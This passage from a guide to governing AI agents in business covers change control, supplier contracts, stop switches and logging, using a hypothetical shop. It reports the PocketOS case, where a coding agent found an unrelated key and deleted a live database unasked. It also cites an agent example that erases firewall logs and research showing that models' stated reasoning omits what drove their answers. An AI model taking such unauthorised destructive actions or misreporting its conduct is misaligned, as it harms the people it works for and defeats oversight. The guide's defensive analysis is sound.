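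| Change | Why it matters | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same claim may get a different answer | Runs old and new versions on the same claims, then releases in stages |
| New tool, or a tool that works differently | The agent can do things nobody assessed | Classifies the risk again and tests forbidden actions |
| Wider permission or higher limit | A fault could cost more | Recalculates the largest loss; both owners must approve |
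| New data or memory | It may contain private details or hostile instructions | Security staff check the source, and testers add cases using it |
| New type of claim or customer | The past error rate may not apply | Returns to human approval while measuring errors |
| Rewritten instructions | A small edit can change many decisions | Repeats the standard tests; the technical owner approves |
| Lower limit, or return to an approved version | It usually reduces the risk | Acts at once and records it afterwards |

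Kang and Wang treat a new model version as a new draft that replaces the old one only if it passes the tests and scores higher. They also flag any live agent whose last test is more than seven days old. That interval is sensible for automatic tests, which take little effort to run, but a full review every week would soon become a formality. The shop could run the automatic tests weekly and let each approval expire after six months, so that an agent with no obvious changes still gets a proper review.

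### Retirement

If the shop changes couriers and the new one pays customers directly for late parcels, the agent will have almost nothing to do. But if it is left running with working credentials, it is still a way into the payment system. Baum describes developers who build an agent for real business work, then move to another job and forget to turn it off.

When an agent's owner leaves or changes jobs, the company should name a new owner or suspend the agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* makes transfers of ownership part of managing an agent's identity, along with revoking its credentials and updating the register when the agent is retired.

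Kang and Wang suggest a grace period of 30 days in which other systems stop relying on the old agent. Staff at the shop would also use that time to settle any open claims. An engineer then revokes the agent's credentials and tries to make a payment with them. If the payment fails, the register entry can change to "retired". The shop should keep the entry and test history, because a customer may complain months later about a payment the agent refused.

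### The Oliver Wyman surveys

In 2026 the consultancy Oliver Wyman surveyed 130 CIOs and CTOs. *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, by Boileau, De Pommerol and colleagues, reports that 70% of them require human approval at each step an agent takes, but only 10% can describe "core governance information for every production agent" when asked.

If all 130 people answered both questions, about 91 require approval at every step and about 13 can give the core information about every agent. Even if all 13 are among the 91, that leaves about 78 people, or 60% of the sample, who require approval at every step but can't give that information for every agent. Their staff may be approving actions by agents that the company could not fully describe.

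The article doesn't define "core governance information", though it would surely include an agent's owner and permissions. Because the test covers "every" agent, a company that could describe 99 of its 100 agents would fail, so the other 90% may still know about many of their agents. The 70% may be too high, since technology leaders can state a policy of approval at each step but can't enforce it on agents they don't know about.

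Only 27% of the CIOs bought or built a governance platform before their first agent, and 60% are now adding governance to a sizeable collection of existing agents. Oliver Wyman sells advice on this kind of reorganisation. Still, a company adding governance late has to start in the middle of the life cycle, with a register of the agents it already runs. It could begin with those that can move money or delete records.

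### Central teams, federations and shared platforms

In a central arrangement, one team builds, approves and runs every agent. In a federated one, each department builds, approves and runs its own agents under common rules. With a shared platform, a central team provides the credentials, logs, caps and testing tools, while departments own their agents and are responsible for the results.

| | Speed | Consistency | Cost |
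|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | Fast for a few agents, then a queue | High | Low at first; specialists are scarce |
| Federated | Fast where a department has the skills | Varies between departments | Each department pays for similar controls |
| Shared platform with local owners | Slow to set up, then fast for standard agents | High for shared controls; local judgement varies | High at first, then low for each extra agent |

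Suppose a central team can assess two agents a week and departments submit three. After six months, 26 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 13 weeks to reach the front. Telukunta and colleagues argue for federated supervision to avoid such a bottleneck. Each department would supervise its own agents within limits set by the company, but agents could go live only through the shared platform.

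Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, argues for a shared technology layer. Without one, each application team has to handle access control, logging and evidence itself. If this costs £40,000 per agent, ten agents cost £400,000. A platform that costs £150,000 plus £10,000 per agent would reduce the total to £250,000. At these prices, the two approaches cost the same for five agents, and a company with only two or three would spend less without a platform.

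Neither argument is based on a comparison of companies organised in different ways. The shared platform still seems best for a company with many agents, because the head of customer service knows what a fair payment is but has no reason to become an expert in credentials. Baum would also place some governance expertise inside departments, which would help local owners judge the information they get from the platform.

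A shared platform also concentrates risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that whoever controls such a platform controls the authority of every agent on it. Without safeguards, one engineer with a stolen password could raise every cap at the shop. The paper recommends that more than one person approve any change to the platform's policies, that nobody be able to alter its log, and that administrators get special access only when they need it.

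A good platform can also release agents faster than people can learn to supervise them. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and 40 form 780. Most pairs will never interact, but somebody has to find out which do. Telukunta and colleagues therefore want companies to fund faster release and better supervision together.

### Who pays for control

In the Oliver Wyman survey of chief executives and committee members, 29% had set aside money for the platform, data and organisational change that agents need. Another 60% had raised overall AI spending without specifying its use. In those companies, testing has to compete with new agents for money, and a new agent is easier to show to the board.

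Automatic testing is cheap. Kang and Wang estimate that it costs $2.10 a month per agent, while running an agent for 10,000 interactions costs up to $84. Their testing figure covers four rounds of five prompts and excludes staff time, which is the larger expense. Checking 20 late-parcel claims a day takes an hour, which costs £5,475 a year at £15 an hour.

The agent saves the customer service department five hours of work a day, worth £27,375 a year. If the department keeps the saving while IT pays for the checks, IT has a reason to check less, and the department has no reason to object until something goes wrong. It makes more sense for the department to pay for the checks out of its saving. The company should fund the platform's basic controls centrally, because departments short of money might otherwise skip them. Registration should be free, since a charge would give people a reason to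 hide their agents.

Spare staff are the easiest cost to forget. If the shop suspends the agent, people must handle its 100 claims a day. The head of customer service could train clerks from other teams and have them settle some claims each month to stay in practice. If the department has cut those hours and nobody remembers how to do the work, the head will hesitate to stop a faulty agent, even if the decision chart gives them the authority to do so.

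### Does the process drive staff away?

A strict approval process could leave the company with less control than a looser one. If approval takes two months, a clerk who wants help this week may not wait for a risk classification, and can instead build an agent on a personal account, where the company has no logs or caps.

"We stopped calling it governance internally," said Akira Bell, CIO and security chief at the research company Mathematica, according to TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*. Staff saw governance as an obstacle, and Bell worried most about the ways they found around it. Mathematica replaced its governance framework with an "enablement" one, meant to build trust and encourage people to work inside the rules. But Bell said business managers could not expect IT to make things easy and also own the risk.

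This is one executive's account, and it gives no figures for workarounds before or after the change. It also doesn't separate the effect of the new name from that of the new framework. A new name alone probably wouldn't help for long if the wait stayed the same. The IBM finding that teams deploy AI faster than IT can track it, which CIO Dive also reported, doesn't show whether staff are avoiding a slow process or their companies have no process at all.

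The objection is a good reason to speed up approval for low-risk agents, but not to drop it for agents that can pay customers. The shop could offer a template for agents that only read internal documents, with narrow credentials and logging built in, and promise a decision within two days. An agent that makes payments would still go through every step. The platform can also block unregistered agents from the shop's own systems, so a clerk gains much less by going around the process.

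The technology executive can then track how long approvals take and how many unregistered agents turn up in the monthly check. If the first check finds four and the executive punishes the people who built them, later ones will be harder to find. The executive could instead give the builders two weeks to register their agents or switch them off, and ask why they didn't apply. If three of them say they expected to wait six weeks, the executive should shorten the wait.

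## Agents bought from suppliers or built outside the IT department

The shop's engineers built the late-parcel agent themselves, so they could choose its credentials, test it and cap its payments. Many other agents come from a supplier that adds one to software the company already uses, a business team that builds its own, or an employee who signs up for one without telling anybody. The company is still responsible for what these agents do. According to Legal 500, guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces UK consumer law, makes clear that using a supplier does not transfer that responsibility.

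### How agents get in

TechTarget's *How to decide which AI features are worth turning on* describes agents that come with a new release of a company's finance software or turn on when its customer database is updated. The company may have approved that software years earlier. Obsidian Security, which sells tools for controlling such features, points out that they inherit the permissions of the software they are part of. An assistant added to a document store can therefore read whatever the store's software can.

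Business teams also build their own agents. An Ernst & Young poll of 500 US executives, reported by TechTarget, found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight. The figure is rough because executives are unlikely to know about every project that skipped approval.

The same problem affects surveys of tools that staff adopt for themselves. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies, 31% of whom said their organisation had unapproved tools in use. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* reports that 62% of 125 US construction executives said staff had used AI on company or project information without authorisation in the past year. A Canadian healthcare manager in the first survey admitted uploading company information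 to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and added that "blocking access doesn't work".

### Finding them

The monthly check of credentials and model bills against the register will find some of these agents. It will miss an assistant inside rented software, because the assistant uses the supplier's credentials and the supplier pays the model bill, so the shop needs to look in several places.

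| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' release notes and settings pages | New features in approved software | Unannounced changes, and settings on a page nobody checked |
| Apps that staff have connected to company accounts | Outside tools that can read email or files | Embedded features, and text pasted into a website |
| Network traffic from company devices | Visits to known AI services | Personal phones, and traffic from a supplier's servers to a model |
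| Invoices and expense claims | Paid subscriptions | Free tools, and features included in an existing licence |
| Lists kept by agent-building platforms | Agents that business teams made there | Agents made anywhere else |
| Asking staff | Tools that leave no trace in company systems | Tools that staff hide or don't recognise as agents |

Comparing two of these lists gives a rough estimate of how many agents are missing from both. Suppose invoices reveal 20 unapproved agents and the list of connected apps reveals 15, with six on both. The company has found 29. The app list includes six of the 20 agents on the invoices, or 30%. If it includes 30% of all the unapproved agents, there are about 50, and 21 are still unknown. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. If staff are more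 likely to connect paid tools to company accounts, the true number is above 50.

How the IT department handles an agent it finds depends on where the agent came from. If the agent belongs to a business team, IT can move it to the shared platform, give it its own credentials and make the head of department its business owner. If the agent is an unapproved tool, IT can cut off its access to company accounts, but should offer staff an approved tool for the same job.

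Embedded agents are harder to control. A company can switch the feature off until somebody has classified its risk, but TechTarget warns that data may still go to an outside model and that a later update may turn the feature back on. The company should therefore check the setting after each update. If it wants to keep the feature but can't restrict it separately, it can narrow the whole product's permissions.

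### From Anthropic to the shop

Several companies can be involved in running one agent, as with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Suppose a buyer at the shop asks Copilot's Researcher agent to compare packaging suppliers. Microsoft's software gathers relevant emails and files, sends text from them to an AI model and returns the answer. The model may come from Anthropic, which runs its models in the data centres of several cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft itself. The shop may have a contract only with Microsoft.

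On 8 December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would turn on Anthropic's models by default for many customers, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). Anthropic would be a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on a supplier's behalf. Customers had until 7 January to opt out, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*. That gave them 30 days, including Christmas. The models were off by default in the UK, the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association.

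A technology executive in London who checked only that setting could have missed a separate one for Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint, which has to be changed independently. Microsoft turns it on by default for UK, EU and EFTA customers whose accounts date from after 25 March 2026. A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* warned that, from 4 May, customers who kept the default would have this data processed outside the EU Data Boundary, the region in which Microsoft undertakes to keep European customers' data.

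Microsoft documents its supply chain fairly well. Even so, a customer can test only part of it.

| Link | What the shop can test | What it must take on trust | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Answers to a fixed set of requests | How it trained the model, and what data it keeps | Model version and behaviour |
| Cloud host | Response times and outages | Where the servers are and who can reach them | Location and spare capacity |
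| Software vendor | Permissions, settings and visible logs | That "off" stops processing on its servers | Defaults, features and choice of model |

The shop's contracts determine whether it hears about these changes in time. Members of a forum of banks, technology companies and academics complained that suppliers often change their products at short notice, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. In June, according to the Bank, members recommended testing both the whole system and its parts, since a supplier can update the model on its own.

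The shop could give a bought agent the same 200 past complaints each week and compare its answers. Staff would notice if the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, because wrong answers would rise from about two to ten, but they could easily miss a rise to 2%.

### How far UK financial firms rely on suppliers

Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm, the share rose from 35% to 53% in two years.

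These figures cover all AI systems, not just agents. Lewis Silkin reports that ten firms accounted for 62% of the high-materiality systems, so a few large buyers could have greatly affected the 53% figure. Legal 500 also cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys. There was probably an increase, but its size is less certain.

Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of firms had deep knowledge of the AI they developed themselves, while 24% had deep knowledge of third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

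Supply is also concentrated. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, compared with 73% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey. The three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54%, compared with 44%. These are shares of relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a system that handles every payment. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans.

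The Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, so regulators directly oversee their services to the financial system. No company that only develops AI models is on the list. Financial firms remain responsible for checking all their suppliers, including these four.

### What to put in the contract

A contract signed before a product contained an agent may have no useful terms about agents. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that existing agreements may not require adequate notice when a supplier substitutes a model or adds a feature. After an incident, the customer may have no right to the supplier's technical records. Only 7% of the construction executives said their companies routinely put AI terms in contracts.

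| Term | What the shop should ask for |
|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, and the old version until the shop has tested the new one |
| Logs | A record of each action and the model version behind it, which the shop can export |
| Audit | Independent test results, and permission to run its own tests |
| Incidents | A deadline for telling the shop, a named contact and preserved records |
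| Liability | A cap based on the possible loss |
| Exit | Usable copies of data and instructions, help with the move, and deletion afterwards |

Suppose the shop pays £24,000 a year for customer service software, and an update adds an agent that can send customers £20 vouchers. The contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. One night a fault causes the agent to send out 3,000 vouchers, and customers spend them all. The shop loses £60,000, which exceeds the £50,000 its board will tolerate from one event. It can recover at most £24,000, perhaps after months of argument, and only if it can show that the supplier was at fault. It may not be able to show this without a right to see the logs.

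A limit in the shop's own systems would protect the shop better. If the agent has to request each voucher code from the shop, the shop can stop issuing codes once their total value reaches £2,000 in a clock hour.

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence about which terms large suppliers accept, but Microsoft's standard terms are public. Microsoft applies its own product terms and data protection commitments to Anthropic's models in its business services, and its copyright commitment covers them in Copilot and Copilot Studio. A customer can therefore hold Microsoft to those commitments without a separate contract with Anthropic. Some preview models come under Anthropic's terms instead and are off by default, according to *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services*.

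Microsoft also accepts a limited duty to give notice, and customers can subscribe to changes in its list of subprocessors. These notices would alert them to a new company on the list, but not to a new version of a listed company's model.

The evidence that suppliers resist these terms is indirect. At the Bank of England's roundtables, financial firms said that AI suppliers' uneven knowledge of the rules for regulated firms slowed contract talks. Some suppliers may be refusing terms because they don't understand why a bank needs them. Several participants wanted the Bank to help agree minimum standards for suppliers. Lewis Silkin's list of the terms financial firms are negotiating includes audit, incidents, model updates and liability, but it doesn't show how often suppliers agree to them. A shop that spends £24,000 a year will usually have to accept the standard terms or use the agent for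 something less risky.

### Checking a supplier's assurance

More companies are questioning their AI suppliers. In ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), a survey of 261 compliance staff and clients, 55% said their firms had strengthened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier. But only 38% had a formal programme for testing what their AI produces. Supplier questionnaires are useful, but they contain only the supplier's own claims. A UK regulator fined TSB's former CIO for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurances.

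The shop can check some promises directly. If the supplier says its agent can't send a voucher above £20, a tester can try to make it send one, as with the refund caps. If the supplier says it logs every action, the shop can choose 20 vouchers from its own records and ask for the matching log entries within two days. Any missing entry would disprove the claim. Receiving all 20 would be encouraging, but a log that omitted 5% of actions would still pass this test about a third of the time.

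An independent auditor's report can cover things the shop can't see, such as who has access to the supplier's servers. Somebody needs to check the report's scope and dates, because a report on the year to March doesn't cover an agent launched the following June. Other promises are hard to verify. A supplier can confirm in writing that it has deleted the shop's data, but the shop can't search the supplier's backups.

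### Testing the exit plan

In 2011 Oracle stopped developing software for a type of server that ran many companies' most important systems. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, recalls that the customers had contracts but no alternatives. Agents could make this problem worse. Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected AI suppliers to become harder to replace as agents spread through firms' main processes.

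An exit plan has to cover both a sudden failure and a planned move. The shop can test its plan for a sudden failure by switching off the customer service agent for a morning and seeing whether staff keep up. If the agent handles 600 complaints a day and each would take a person six minutes, staff would need 60 hours to do a full day's work, which is about nine people. The test will show whether the shop has enough people who still know the job and have access to the records they need.

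For a planned move, staff export a sample of the data, load it into another product and run the same 200 complaints through it, timing each step. Suppose the results suggest 45 days to choose and contract a supplier, 30 to transfer the data and connect the systems, 14 for testing and 14 for a gradual release, a total of 103 days. If the existing supplier can end the service with 90 days' notice, people will have to handle complaints for 13 days, costing £11,700 at £15 an hour. The shop can budget for that or negotiate a longer notice period.

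A company can also switch suppliers faster if it keeps its instructions, test cases and caps outside the supplier's product. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes a similar approach for cyber-defence tools, in which a separate layer of software makes it easier to swap models or suppliers.

The replacement may depend on the same model or cloud host as the original. It would still protect the shop if the first supplier closed or raised its prices, but an outage at the shared model or host could stop both products. The FCA expects financial firms to have fallback options and to understand their reliance on any single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The shop should ask both suppliers which model and host they use. If they share either one, the shop would have to fall back on the nine people during an outage there.

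## Stopping an agent and finding out what it did

The staff who cover for an agent during an outage also have to cover for it when the company switches it off on purpose. Suppose that at 2:50 on a Sunday morning, a faulty update makes the shop's refund agent start paying £200 refunds that the shop doesn't owe, 20 times a minute. Somebody has to notice, decide to stop the agent and stop it. They then have to revoke its credentials, check the systems that depend on it, save the evidence and repair the data.

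### Detecting, deciding and executing

The time it takes to stop an agent has three parts. Detection lasts from the agent's first error, such as a wrong refund, until someone who can act has seen the problem. Decision lasts until that person is sure they have the authority to stop the agent. Execution lasts until the agent can't take another action.

Suppose first that the shop has not prepared. The refunds reach the £20,000 hourly cap at 2:55, and the payment system alerts the engineer on duty, who logs in and sees the run of identical refunds at 3:01. The cap reset at 3:00, so the agent is already paying refunds again, and it reaches the cap a second time at 3:05. The engineer doesn't know whether they may switch off a service that customers use, so they ring the head of customer service, who is asleep, and then the technology executive, who approves the shutdown at 3:26. The engineer finds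 the right setting four minutes later, by which time the shop has lost £40,000.

| Part of the stop | Unprepared | Prepared | What the shop changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | An alarm goes off at the eleventh £200 refund in a minute |
| Deciding | 25 minutes | 2 minutes | The engineer may stop the agent without asking |
| Executing | 4 minutes | 1 minute | The register entry names one tested switch |
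| Total | 40 minutes | 9 minutes | |
| Loss | £40,000 | £20,000 | The agent stops at 2:59, before the new hour |

The technology executive can most easily shorten the time spent deciding, because that requires only a written rule. Faster execution requires some engineering. Detection is the hardest to improve, because some faults set off no alarm. If the agent were wrongly refusing refunds, the shop might not notice for weeks.

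For some faults, the shop can decide on a response in advance and have software carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends automated responses that are pre-approved, narrow and reversible. The advice is about attackers, but it also suits a faulty agent. If the payment system refused the eleventh £200 refund in a minute and suspended the agent, the shop would lose £2,000. The agent pays only three or four refunds a minute even in a busy hour, so false alarms should be rare. Each would only delay some refunds until an engineer had checked the agent.

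*Agent Incident Response* (2026), by the risk-software vendor Kovrr, argues that a competent team can contain an agent in minutes but needs longer to work out what kind of incident it is. The engineer therefore shouldn't wait to learn whether the cause is an attacker or a bad update before stopping the agent. But containing it in minutes depends on the team knowing where the switch is, and some of the incidents in the IBM survey took more than four hours to contain.

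### Who may stop an agent at night

The engineer on duty should have written authority to stop any agent at any hour without asking. An unnecessary stop makes a few customers wait until morning for their refunds, but when a stop is needed, each minute spent seeking permission can cost the shop £4,000. Restarting can be slower, and should wait until the technology executive and the head of customer service know the cause and approve the restart.

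Some published guidance would slow the engineer down. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample chart of roles for taking a model offline. An engineer does the work, an incident commander is accountable, and legal and compliance staff are consulted. An engineer who followed this literally at three in the morning would have to find a commander and a lawyer before taking the model offline. The framework tells companies to adapt the chart, so the shop could make the engineer on duty the commander until somebody more senior takes over, and inform the lawyers afterwards.

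Engineers won't use their authority to stop an agent if they expect to be punished for it. The technology executive should promise that nobody will be disciplined for stopping an agent in good faith, and will have to keep that promise even when someone stops an agent that was working properly on the busiest Saturday of the year. Stopping an agent can also do harm in a few cases. If the shop had an agent that booked couriers, a sudden stop would leave parcels in the warehouse, so the agent's register entry should include a fallback for the engineer to switch to.

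The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through a scenario, and separate hands-on drills that measure response times. The shop needs both, because staff can learn from a discussion that nobody knows who decides when the technology executive is on a plane, but only a drill will show them that the off switch doesn't work. For example, a tester could send the refund agent a burst of fake requests one night, with payments blocked, without telling the engineer on call when to expect them. The newest engineer on the rota is the best person to test, because whoever built the agent would find a way to stop it even if the switch failed.

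The company should time each part of the drill. The template in Microsoft's *Incident response workflow* has entries for when staff detected, assessed and contained an incident. The company should add the time of the agent's first wrong action, because a timeline that begins with detection can't show how long detection took.

### Why stopping can cause problems

An agent may be halfway through a job when it stops. Suppose the bank has received a refund instruction but the order still shows the refund as unpaid. A clerk then sees the order and pays again. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a number that the payment system will accept only once. The switch could also let the agent finish recording a payment it has already made, while blocking new payments.

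When an agent is stopped, other software may still be waiting for it. A complaints agent that gets no answer about a refund may keep asking, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical failure in which overloaded agents produce false outputs and other agents treat those outputs as true. They also note that some agents can create others to do part of a task, so a switch that stops only the first agent may leave the agents it created running.

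Engineers hesitate to revoke an agent's credentials when other systems share them. If the refund agent uses the same key as the accounting software, revoking the key stops the accounting software as well. Giving each agent its own identity avoids this problem and makes the logs easier to read.

Stopping an agent may not undo what it has already done. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal. Stopping it then would have prevented further removals but would not have restored that customer's place.

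Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that companies may shut down whole systems unnecessarily when they don't know how far a fault has spread. The shop could have a switch that removes only the agent's ability to make payments, so that the agent could still look up orders for the clerks who take over.

### After the stop

The engineer next revokes the agent's credentials, in case another copy of the agent, or an attacker, is using them. Issuing a new key may not disable the old one. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, warned users of Prisma's databases about this in October, because an intruder may have read passwords and keys that customers stored with the cloud company Railway. Some systems also save a decision to allow access and keep relying on it after the key is revoked. The engineer should therefore try the old key and confirm that the system refuses it.

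The register lists the systems connected to the agent. Staff check each system for changes since 2:50, including changes that were correct responses to a wrong refund. The warehouse software, for instance, may have closed 100 returns because its records showed the customers had been refunded.

The engineer should copy these records before anyone repairs them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies even before containing an incident, but containment should come first when the agent is losing £4,000 a minute. Suspending the agent's key first rarely conflicts with preserving evidence, because it destroys nothing. Other containment steps in the same framework, such as resetting an agent's memory or purging its conversation history, would destroy evidence and should wait until the copies are safe. The engineer should also write down when they learned of the fault, because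 legal reporting deadlines may run from then.

Staff then restore the damaged data to a separate copy, check it, and add the genuine transactions made since the backup. They can't recover money paid out in wrong refunds this way, but they can give the head of customer service a list of the 100 wrong refunds, and the head decides whether to ask for the money back.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case of a company's agent destroying live data happened at PocketOS, which makes car rental software. It took place on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

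Crane, the company's founder, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when a credential didn't match. It searched for another key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains at Railway, which also hosted its database. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it used the key to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and every recent backup that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

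Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the rental companies rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Companies that had signed up since the backup were missing from the database, though the payment system was still billing them.

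When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Those 30 hours are often mistaken for the length of the outage. The data came back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and that Cooper confirmed this timing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

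PocketOS waited about two days for work that took half an hour, and it isn't clear why. In his first account, Crane quotes Cooper replying to Crane's early messages, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's later statement that Cooper acted as soon as he found out.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms Crane's central facts: the agent found a key with access to the whole account, and one request deleted the volume. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a request sent by software took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48 hours to those requests within a week (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

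Crane wrote that every Railway key had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab describes keys restricted to one project or environment, which limits where a key works but not necessarily what it can do there. A key for managing live web domains might still have been able to delete live data.

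They also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived, but PocketOS could hardly have relied on it. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

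Six controls could have prevented the loss or shortened the outage, and PocketOS could have put three of them in place without waiting for a supplier. The argument about blame is less useful. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", and Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, put much of the fault on PocketOS. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

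| Point in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential problem and looked for a way round it | An isolated workspace containing only test data and test keys | PocketOS |
| It found a key in an unrelated file | A protected store for keys that the agent cannot open | PocketOS |
| The key for web domains could delete the database | A key restricted to the one action it was for | Railway |
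| Railway carried out the deletion at once | A 48-hour delay, or confirmation by a person through another channel | Railway |
| The visible backups disappeared too | A recent copy with another provider, under a different login | PocketOS |
| Recovery took two days to arrange | An emergency contact at the supplier, and a restore test that used it | Both |

Stop authority and a faster alarm would have made no difference here, because the deletion took only nine seconds.

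ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* suggests testing whether a company in this position can show, a month later, that the same behaviour would now hit a barrier. This is a good test, and although ServiceNow sells such barriers, the test doesn't require its products. PocketOS could put a dummy key in a file, give an agent the same task and see whether the agent can reach the key.

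### What to log

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the agent did from records made at the time. Running the agent again may give a different result, as Microsoft points out in its advice on AI incidents, so the log has to contain the model's actual output.

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| What information did the agent have? | Its instructions, the customer's message, documents it retrieved and anything in its memory |
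| Which version was running? | Exact versions of the model, instructions and tools |
| What did it do? | The model's raw output, and every tool call with its details and result |
| On whose authority? | The agent's identity, the credential it used and any approval |
| Did the limits work? | Requests that the limits refused, as well as those they allowed |
| What changed? | The receiving system's own record, before and after |
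| Which entries belong together? | A session number, and times from synchronised clocks |

The Coalition for Secure AI's list of log fields covers much of this, including model versions, tool calls and session numbers. The credential used for each action is worth adding. The important fact at PocketOS was that the agent had used a key meant for something else, which a log that recorded only "volume deleted" would not have shown.

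The agent's log shouldn't be the only record. The six security agencies recommend independent monitoring that compares an agent's reports with system logs, according to Mayer Brown (2026). If the refund agent's log shows 97 refunds for an hour in which the payment system made 100, three are missing from the agent's log. Crane had two such records, the log of the agent's session and the deletion event on Railway's dashboard, and he showed both to ServiceNow.

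The agent must also be unable to change the log. The security agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. An employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The company should send each log entry straight to a separate system where the agent's credentials can add records but not edit or delete them.

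Storage is cheap at this scale. If each refund produced 100 kilobytes of records, 2,000 refunds a day would fill about 73 gigabytes in a year. Privacy is the harder problem, because the log will contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The shop should restrict who can read the log and decide in advance when to delete it, keeping it long enough to cover complaints that arrive months later.

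### The agent's own explanation

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Newspapers called this a confession, but some parts of the reply are much better evidence than others.

An investigator can check some of the agent's account against the session log, such as its statement that it deleted the volume without anybody asking it to. No log entry can directly confirm its statement that it "guessed", because that describes a cause. When someone asks a model to explain an earlier action, it produces new text from the conversation so far and the question. If a founder angrily asks about broken rules, an apology that lists those rules is a likely answer, whatever led to the deletion. ServiceNow warns that such an account may have no causal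 connection with what happened, and advises companies to demand the session log.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the log may contain it. This is better evidence because it comes before the action, but it can still leave out something that influenced the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

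Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), compared a model's explanation with the computation behind it. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The researchers found that one process inside the model had estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, so the explanation did not match how the model had reached its answer.

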